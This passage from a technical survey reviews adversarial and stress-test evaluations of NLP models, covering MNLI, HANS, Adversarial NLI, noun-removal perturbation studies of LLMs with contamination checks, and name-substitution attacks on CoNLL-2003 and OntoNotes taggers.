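On MNLI's two test sets, accuracy fell to 0.90% and 0.80% with 15 and 16 queries. The main gain is in speed. Thirteen queries is very few, since ranking the words of an average hypothesis takes about eight, but that count excludes the queries used to train the attacker. The untrained version brought accuracy below 6%, so most of the drop came from letting a language model suggest replacements freely, and training accounted for only the last few points.

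Chen and colleagues also report that their attack changed 5.1% of the text, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler, but the two percentages may not be shares of the same text. Changing one word in an 8-word hypothesis alters about 12% of it, so 5.1% makes sense only as a share of the premise and hypothesis together.

Nothing in the attack ensures that the original label stays correct. The researchers had planned a second reward for similarity of meaning, but they set its weight to zero in the inference experiments. They did not check grammar, which they name as a limitation, and they report no human judgements. In one clearly valid published example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with "g", which a person would take for a typing error, and BERT's answer changed from entailment (92% confidence) to neutral (58%). Other unrestricted replacements could easily change what a hypothesis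 claims, and the experience with TextFooler suggests that many would. The 2.03% is therefore a lower bound on how often BERT gives a defensible answer under this attack.

The paper describes BERT-based classifiers as large language models, but its inference results cover only fine-tuned encoders. They show that an attacker who can read the confidence scores of a BERT trained on SNLI can still mislead it easily, sometimes with one stray letter. An LLM that receives the two sentences in a prompt has not learned its answers from SNLI's labels alone, so it is less likely to depend on the words that give those labels away. Its training text also included many typing errors, so a stray letter may well not change its answer. The experiment cannot confirm this, and testing an LLM on the pairs that fooled BERT would not settle it either, because the attack chose those pairs to exploit BERT's weaknesses.

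Researchers still use SNLI to evaluate LLMs. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses its development set of 10,000 pairs. Those pairs have been public since 2015, so contamination is possible here too. Researchers can check for it with newly rewritten premises. A model that recognises the old hypothesis and recalls its label will answer wrongly when the new premise changes the correct label.

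## MNLI, HANS and Adversarial NLI

MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) covers a much wider range of English than SNLI's photo captions, which describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the corpus, which has about 433,000 pairs. The premises come from ten kinds of writing and speech, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions as SNLI's workers. The labels are roughly as reliable as SNLI's, with all five workers agreeing on 58.2% of the pairs they checked.

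### Familiar and unfamiliar genres

MNLI's 392,702 training pairs come from five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The development and test sets each have 2,000 pairs from each of these genres and from each of five others: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press and short articles about language. Test pairs from the first five genres are called "matched", and those from the other five "mismatched".

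MNLI's variety lets researchers test constructions that SNLI hardly contains. Verbs such as "know" and "believe" appear in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs but in 19% of MNLI's. For modal verbs such as "should", the figures are below 1% and 28%, and for negation they are 5% and 31%. If a model trained only on captions misunderstands a sentence about what someone believes, it may have seen too few such sentences in training. This explanation is less plausible for a model trained on MNLI.

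The mismatched pairs also show that models lose very little accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text when nobody is trying to mislead them. ESIM, the strongest of the first three networks, scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. Williams and colleagues expected the gap to grow as models fitted the training genres better, but it stayed small. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports 86.7% and 86.4% for BERT on the matched and mismatched development sets, and 90.8% and 90.6% for RoBERTa.

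However, this is a mild test. The same ESIM scored only 60.7% on SNLI, although SNLI is the easier dataset for a model trained on it. All ten MNLI genres use the same method of writing hypotheses, so they share its annotation artefacts. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, from SNLI and MNLI together, it labelled 62.0% of the pairs correctly in both the matched and the mismatched set, against about 36% for always choosing the most common label. A model that relies on these artefacts can therefore handle a new genre without losing accuracy.

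### HANS and three unreliable rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI also use a different kind of shortcut, which compares the two sentences but ignores most of their grammar. They described three such heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
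- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

All three conclusions are wrong, but the rules usually give the right label on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could learn that such pairs are contradictions and still apply the rule elsewhere.

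HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set for testing whether a model relies on the heuristics or infers correctly. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. They chose words to make every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant construction. Because neutral and contradictory pairs were hard to tell apart, they labelled both "non-entailment". The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence and SPINN uses a grammatical parse.

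| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. Its average over the six parts is about 55%, close to the 50% that a program always giving that answer would score. A single HANS score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports results for the non-entailed half.

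BERT got 39% of the non-entailed pairs right when the hypothesis recombined two joined nouns, as when "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" becomes "The actor saw the doctor". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT could probably tell subject from object, since an earlier study had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects. They argue that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that distinction. SPINN learned more than ESIM from the same training data, so model design also mattered somewhat.

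People, like models, found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not following the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 crowdworkers for missing at least one easy control question, so the 76% reflects the more careful workers.

### Sentences with a harmless addition

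Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had already built a broader challenge set from MNLI. They read 100 errors by the best sentence-encoding network of the time, looked for common causes and wrote software to generate six tests:

- Antonyms: replace a word in a sentence with its opposite, which should produce a contradiction.
- Numbers: change a quantity, or put "more than" or "less than" in front of it.
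- Word overlap: add "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Negation: add "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Length: add "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- Spelling: misspell a word in the hypothesis.

The original label stays correct after the additions because joining a sentence to something that is always true doesn't change what it entails. Annotators agreed with the intended label for 91% of the sampled word-overlap pairs, 85% of the length pairs and 86% of the antonym pairs.

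Naik and colleagues compared six networks on MNLI and on tests inspired by one network's errors. That network had the highest MNLI score, 74.2% on matched pairs, but scored 47.2% on word overlap, 39.5% on negation and 15.1% on antonyms. It came last on the number, word-overlap, negation and spelling tests. It may have done poorly partly because the tests came from its own mistakes.

### What raised the scores

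A low score on such a test can mean that the training data lacked the right examples or that the model cannot learn from them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference models, describes how to distinguish the two by training the model further on part of the challenge set and testing it on the rest. In a similar experiment, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, and added them to the training data. BERT's accuracy then rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score stayed at about 84%.

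To test whether BERT had only learned the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30. Some of the learning carried over to the omitted templates. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% even though it had trained on no such pairs. But when the training omitted entailed pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still contained many non-entailed passives, and BERT had probably learned to reject all passive premises. Accuracy also fell, from 100% to 3%, on premises beginning with words such as "because". In both cases BERT had gone from accepting too many pairs to rejecting too many.

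The added examples also helped with comparative sentences from another group's dataset, such as one about whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On the non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Debiasing methods leave the data alone and change the training. In one common version, researchers first train a weak model that sees only the known clue, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. They then train the main model jointly with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities:

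p(label | pair) ∝ p_main(label | pair) × p_bias(label | clue)

When the weak model already gives the correct label a high probability, the main model gains little from learning the same clue, so it learns mostly from the pairs on which the clue fails. Researchers discard the weak model at test time. The method needs no new sentences, but in this form someone has to know the clue in advance. Success on HANS therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using other clues.

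Larger pretrained models also did better. *Lost in Inference* compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models, without training them on the task. Accuracy rose with size on HANS, as on MNLI, SNLI and ANLI, even though the three Llama models were trained on the same amount of text. The models did poorly without at least one worked example in the prompt. A Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch for the study on two trillion tokens (word pieces), never scored above chance on HANS.

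More training data of the same kind is a less reliable remedy. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected training on text written by a language model to make the heuristics worse. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MNLI, had a second copy write about 1.8 million similar pairs, and trained the first copy further on samples of up to 73,080 of them. In the synthetic text, 3.9% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But this overlap was hardly a stronger clue to entailment, since about 92% of pairs with this overlap were entailments in the synthetic text and 90% in MNLI.

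The results were inconsistent. The predicted combination of a better MNLI score and a worse HANS score appeared clearly at only one of six starting points, a model first trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. In most settings, additional human-written pairs helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than synthetic ones. Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately bad training set in which all entailed hypotheses, and no others, used only words from their premises. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs then fell towards zero. A model's use of the heuristic therefore depends heavily on the proportion of training examples that contradict it, which ordinary synthetic data did not change much.

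### Three rounds of questions against the current model

Templates test only the failures that researchers already suspect. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues instead paid crowdworkers to find failures. AdversarialQA used a similar approach for question answering.

1. A worker received a premise of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label.
2. A model labelled the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
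3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the pair, with a third to settle disagreements.
4. The researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and started the next round against it.

In one example, the premise is that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. Asked for a contradiction, the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model predicted "entailment".

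Round 1 of Adversarial NLI used BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. Round 2 used several copies of RoBERTa trained on those two datasets, the round 1 pairs and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. A randomly chosen copy judged each attempt, so workers could not exploit the quirks of any single copy. Round 3 added the round 2 pairs to the training data and took premises from news, fiction, speech and instructions as well as Wikipedia. The training sets for the three rounds contain 16,946, 45,460 and 100,459 pairs, and the test sets contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200. All test pairs are confirmed model errors, but the training sets also include pairs that the model got right.

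In round 1 of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, and the checkers confirmed errors on 18.3% of attempts. In round 2 the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. In round 3 the confirmed error rate was 6.9% on Wikipedia text. The falling rate suggests that the later models were harder to fool.

The table gives the first accuracy scores. Guessing would get 33%. XLNet is another encoder from the same period. "All" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

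| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

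### Whose weaknesses ANLI measures

As with AdversarialQA, part of each low score may come from which model the workers faced, and the results partly support this. BERT scored zero in round 1 because the pairs were selected for fooling it, since RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got almost half of them right. In rounds 2 and 3, where the workers faced RoBERTa, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa despite being generally weaker. When trained on all the data, XLNet also beat RoBERTa on both later rounds, though it did worse on round 1 and on MNLI. Nie and colleagues conclude that the three models have different weaknesses.

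They also reply to the objection. The copies of RoBERTa used as opponents scored only about 20% on their own rounds, although each test pair had fooled just one randomly chosen copy. The workers must therefore have found errors that the copies shared. BERT trained only on SNLI and MNLI did worse than guessing on rounds 2 and 3, so many of the errors were not unique to RoBERTa. ANLI is good evidence that encoders of 2019 shared serious weaknesses, but it is a biased way to rank BERT against RoBERTa.

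ANLI's hypotheses also contain some clues to the label. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, so the words that give away labels in MNLI don't help on ANLI. After training on ANLI as well, the hypothesis-only model reached 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. The full RoBERTa, which was also given the premises, beat it by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test is, but it also makes a score of 45% on round 3 weak evidence that a model trained on ANLI uses the premise at all.

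Training on ANLI improved some of the stress-test scores. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on the number test and from 81.6% to 85.9% on matched antonym pairs. Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests that gained most, but in their results RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed on either, going from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap.

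### Removing the nouns

The attacks described so far preserve or control the correct label, and a good model should keep answering correctly. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) instead damage the text until a person often could no longer choose a label, and measure how much of a model's accuracy remains.

Suppose a premise reads "The committee approved the budget in March" and the hypothesis reads "The committee never approved the budget". Without nouns, they become "The approved the in" and "The never approved the". Nobody can tell who approved what, or whether the two sentences concern the same thing. But "never" remains, and a model that had learned that this word points to a contradiction in MNLI could still label the pair correctly.

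To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate retained performance, the share of a model's accuracy above chance that survives the damage:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact text, s_pert the score on damaged text and c the score from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so

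R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

An R of 100 means that removing the nouns did not lower the model's performance, and an R of 0 means that the model then did no better than guessing.

The tests covered fine-tuned encoders and eight LLMs, which received each pair in a prompt without training on the task. The weights of OLMo 3, Qwen3.8 and Muse Glimmer are available to download, while the other LLMs ran on a hosted service. The table gives accuracy on intact text and R without nouns. The ANLI columns are averages over the three rounds.

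| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
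| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. OLMo 3 kept about the same share on MNLI with seven billion parameters as with 32 billion. With the words shuffled, Qwen, Muse Glimmer and the two OLMo models kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any ANLI round.

Without nouns, the text often no longer supports any particular answer, so a model that relied on the meaning of the sentences should lose much of its accuracy. High retention is therefore closer to overstability than to robustness. Very different systems all show high retention on MNLI and much lower retention on ANLI, so the cause probably lies in the MNLI pairs. An R of 72 suggests that a large part of the dataset can be solved without the words a reader would need.

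Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained RoBERTa on MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. It scored 77.7% on test pairs without nouns and 85.8% on intact pairs, only two points below its score after normal training. Putting five noun-free examples in the prompt gave the LLMs no comparable gain and worked about as well as using five intact ones.

R has its own weakness, because it divides by the accuracy above chance on intact text. RoBERTa lost 15 points on MNLI and about 18 on ANLI, a fairly small difference. Its R is much lower on ANLI mainly because its accuracy on the intact text was only 23 points above chance. For the stronger LLMs, the contrast between MNLI and ANLI doesn't depend on this division. Qwen lost 20 points on MNLI and 33 on the first round of ANLI by the corrected measure described next.

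### When the model favours one answer

Damaged text pushes many LLMs towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% on intact text. Its accuracy falls partly because the damaged text contains less information and partly because the damage biases it against the other two labels.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separate the two effects by adjusting the score that the model assigns to each label. For each kind of damage, they calculate the label's average score over all items and subtract it:

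corrected score(label, item) = score(label, item) − average score(label)

The label with the highest corrected score becomes the model's answer. For example, suppose a model's average score is −0.2 for "neutral" and −2.0 for "contradiction", and its scores for one pair are −0.3 and −1.2. Without the correction, the model would answer "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.1 for "neutral" and 0.8 for "contradiction", so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The method doesn't use the correct labels.

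For DeepSeek, the correction raises R on MNLI from 22 to 49. The corrected figure measures how much information about the label remains in the model's scores, but someone who submitted a single damaged pair would still get the uncorrected answer. The correction requires access to the scores, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't provide. Their R values come from uncorrected answers and may be lower than they would be after correction, so Mistral's 36, the lowest on MNLI, isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

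### Testing for memorised pairs

Another explanation is that MNLI was in the LLMs' training data and they recognise the pairs even without nouns. This is plausible because MNLI has been public since 2017. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of contamination in three ways.

Researchers hid one word in each item and asked Qwen to guess it. Qwen guessed 56% of the hidden MNLI words exactly, but many of those words also appeared in the item's other sentence, where the model could copy them. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 29%, about the same as on ANLI (27% to 34%). Without this restriction, the test would have falsely indicated contamination.

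Next they measured the probability a model assigned to the rarest words in each item, which tends to be higher for text seen in training. OLMo 3 32B assigned its highest probabilities to the first two rounds of ANLI. The premises in those rounds come from Wikipedia, so the model's training data probably included the articles.

In the most direct check, the researchers searched an earlier version of OLMo's published training data for exact runs of 13 words from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. The hypotheses were written for the benchmarks, and only 1% to 4% of those with at least 13 words had a match. If familiar text made models robust, they should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI.

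They then compared the items whose premises they had found to the other items, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. The 95% interval excluded zero in seven of the 80 comparisons, with differences in both directions, where chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was less than a point, so familiar premises gave the models no visible advantage. But the search can't detect reworded copies, and it found too few hypotheses to test whether familiar ones help.

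*Lost in Inference* reached a similar conclusion with another method. It marked test items that shared eight-word sequences with the training data of two Llama-type models, then compared scores with and without those items. It marked large parts of MNLI and SNLI but found virtually no score inflation, probably because the matches were premises from public sources. It found almost no matches for HANS, whose sentences come from templates. Nearly every ANLI item had a match, leaving too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

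### Which words carry the clues

If clues in the hypothesis explain the retained accuracy, removing nouns should lower accuracy less on pairs that a hypothesis-only baseline labels correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple baseline of this kind on single words and word pairs. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI pairs and 42% to 43% of ANLI pairs correctly. They used its answers to split the pairs into "easy" and "hard", as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI.

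On MNLI, removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. The difference was 4.0 points for the smaller OLMo and 2.0 for Qwen. The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which reduced the committee example to "committee approved budget March" and "committee approved budget", without the clue "never". This time, scores fell by 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy pairs than on hard ones. One would expect this reversal if the models had been relying on negations and other small words.

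The evidence from the other LLMs is weaker. Muse Glimmer showed the pattern for only two kinds of damage, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference on MNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs, the opposite of the prediction. These models may use clues that a simple word-counting classifier misses, such as the lexical overlap that HANS tests. The hosted models may also have memorised MNLI, since their training data are unknown.

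### 368 pairs that no model could have seen

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a new test set to rule out memorization. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs outside the comparison, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, the LLMs received MNLI's instructions and examples. For the cue-free style, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels all matched the intended one and for which nobody reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

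The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The table gives R for the LLMs.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
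| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs, at levels close to or above their results on MNLI. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. Memorization can't explain either result, because the pairs were new. Within the MNLI-style pairs, removing nouns lowered accuracy 11 to 28 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models. GPT-4o and the other hosted models showed this difference here, though they had not on MNLI.

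This is the strongest evidence in the paper, though the sets are small. With about 150 pairs in each style, a difference such as DeepSeek's 53 against 49 means little on its own. The agreement of eight models is more convincing, but they all answered the same pairs, so an accidental difference between the two sets, such as the greater length of the cue-free hypotheses, could have affected them all in the same way. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The classifier's 41.9% shows only that MNLI's clues are mostly absent. LLM-written hypotheses can have strong clues of their own, as Proebsting and Poliak found with SNLI's instructions, and a classifier trained on MNLI might not detect them.

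High retention doesn't always come from clues in the wording either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, damaging the evidence passages but leaving the questions intact. With no evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier could not predict the answers from the wording of the questions. The models probably knew the answers from their general training. So a high R shows that a model can do without the missing text, but researchers need further tests to find out how.

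### One model that reasons first

Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the only system in the comparison that did not follow the pattern. It scored higher on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI, and without nouns it kept nearly the same share on both, 38% and 43%. According to the paper, every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI. In the table, however, Mistral Large 3 kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, about one and a half times as much, and DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer also fall slightly short of twice.

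The result for Grok is less certain than the others because the researchers ran it on only the first 400 items of each task and could not correct for answer bias. An R of 43 corresponds to an accuracy of about 50% without nouns. With 400 items, the 95% interval around that accuracy is roughly five points either way, so R could be between about 30 and 56 even if the score on intact text were exact. Grok also retained more of its performance on the new MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones, so the cues still affected it despite its reasoning. Results from one model aren't enough to establish whether reasoning caused the difference. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would be a better test, but Grok 4.7 doesn't allow this.

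### Where current models stand

On intact ANLI, LLMs now do much better than the encoders of 2019, without any training on it. Grok averaged 77.9%, Qwen 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%, compared with 56.1% for a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI. In 2024, *Lost in Inference* found no Llama 3.1 or Mistral model above 70% on the third round, which is the hardest. The LLM averages above include the easier early rounds, so they don't show exactly how much scores on the hardest round have changed. The comparison leaves out models from Anthropic and Google, and its only OpenAI system, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the best systems of late 2026 may well score higher.

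MNLI no longer separates strong models well. Qwen and the two OLMo models score about 89%, close to the fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the lower scores of the others are hard to interpret. Muse Glimmer got only 67.2% on MNLI, largely because it favoured one answer, but 98.8% on the new MNLI-style pairs after correction. Some of MNLI's labels are also open to dispute. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 of the MNLI pairs where Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the label and found some ambiguity in every one. For one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer.

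All eight LLMs scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free pairs with the text intact. This shows that they can draw simple inferences without MNLI's cues, at least on pairs where a volunteer's label matched the intended one. MNLI accuracy alone can't show whether a model used inference or cues, because a correct answer counts the same either way.

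## CoNLL-2003 and changed names

A sentence in CoNLL-2003 can contain several names, each with its own label, while an item in the inference and sentiment datasets has only one label. A system that labels names, called a tagger, can therefore get some names in a sentence right and others wrong. An attacker can change either the names or the words around them.

The English data consist of Reuters news from August 1996 to August 1997, with 14,041 sentences for training, 3,250 for development and 3,453 for testing. They contain about 35,000 names of four types: person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC) and miscellaneous (MISC), which includes nationalities, products and events. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) found that almost all the test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996.

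Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, sorted the 231 test articles by subject and format. They counted 101 articles about sport, and 73 that consist only of data under a headline, such as match results or share prices. By Liu and Ritter's counts, 71 lists of sports results contain 2,577 of the 5,648 names in the test set, or 46%. A line in such a list has few words besides the names, so it gives a tagger little context and leaves few words for an attack on context to change.

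### Scoring whole names

Each word's tag shows whether the word is part of a name and, if so, the name's type and the word's position in it. In the usual scheme, B marks the first word of a name, I marks each later word and O marks words outside any name. The table shows an invented tagger's output for the example sentence from the introduction.

| Word | Correct tag | Tagger's answer |
|---|---|---|
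| Maria | B-PER | O |
| Lopez | I-PER | B-PER |
| left | O | O |
| Siemens | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| for | O | O |
| a | O | O |
| job | O | O |
| in | O | O |
| Lima | B-LOC | B-ORG |

The tagger made a boundary error by finding only half of "Maria Lopez", and a type error by calling Lima an organisation. A name counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type match:

precision = correct names / names the tagger found

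recall = correct names / names in the text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tagger found three names and the text contains three, but only "Siemens" matches. Precision, recall and F1 are all 33%, although six of the nine tags are right. If the tagger had missed "Maria Lopez" completely, precision would have risen to 50% and F1 to 40%. Finding half of a name therefore lowers F1 more than missing it completely, because the partial name counts as both a missed name and a wrong one.

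### Carrying the tags along

When an attack changes the wording, it has to update the tags too. If "Lima" becomes "Buenos Aires", the single tag B-LOC must become B-LOC and I-LOC. Otherwise the tagger loses points for a correct answer.

In *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) used an online service to paraphrase about 500 CoNLL-2003 sentences. The service sometimes altered the names, for example by shortening "United States" to "U.S.", or divided the text into words differently. They discarded any sentence for which their software could not match the old tags to the new words, which left 399 sentences.

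Replacing a name can also change the correct type, even if both names are places. According to Rueda and colleagues, the annotation guidelines treat a country's name as a location when it stands for the national team, but a city's name as an organisation when it stands for a local club. Srinivasan and Vajjala open their paper with the sentence "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes", in which a tagger labelled Syria as a location. When they replaced "Syria" with "Hyderabad", the tagger changed its label to organisation, which they count as an error. But Hyderabad is a city, so a reader following the guidelines would take it for a club and also label it as an organisation.

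Changing the context can also change a name's correct label. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) gives the example of "Wilson", which is a company when the word "rackets" appears nearby. If an attack replaces "rackets" with "guidance", "Wilson" becomes a person, so a tagger that changes its label from company to person is correct.

### Replacing the names

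*Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the names in existing datasets with names from several populous countries and kept the rest of the text. In one sentence, the defender Hassan Abbas became Ritwika Tomar. Because the context is the same in each version, researchers can compare how well a tagger recognises names from different countries. According to the summary in *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), taggers did worse on names from certain countries.

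Lin and colleagues built a larger attack using Wikidata, a public database of facts. They ran it on OntoNotes, a dataset with 18 types of name, rather than on CoNLL-2003. For each name in the test set, their software looks up the class of its Wikidata entry, such as "big city" for Beijing, and substitutes a random name from the same class, such as Bari. It replaces people's names with random combinations of first, middle and last names.

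The new names were mostly unfamiliar to the taggers. In the original test set, 76% of the words in the names of countries, cities and states also occur in the training data, compared with 17% after the attack. Lin and colleagues also chose difficult names, keeping only those that the taggers got wrong when each name stood alone as a sentence.

The second attack changes the context. It masks up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and uses BERT to suggest replacements, much as BERT-Attack does for film reviews. It picks from the suggestions ranked between 100 and 200 rather than the most likely ones, so that the new words are less predictable but still fit the grammar. It creates several versions of each sentence and chooses one that lowers the weakest tagger's score.

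The table gives F1 on OntoNotes. CRF is a final layer that chooses all the tags of a sentence together.

| Tagger | Unaltered | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
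| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

New names lowered RoBERTa-CRF's score by 29 points, and new context words lowered it by about five. Of the names that had errors under at least one of these attacks, only 4% had errors under both.

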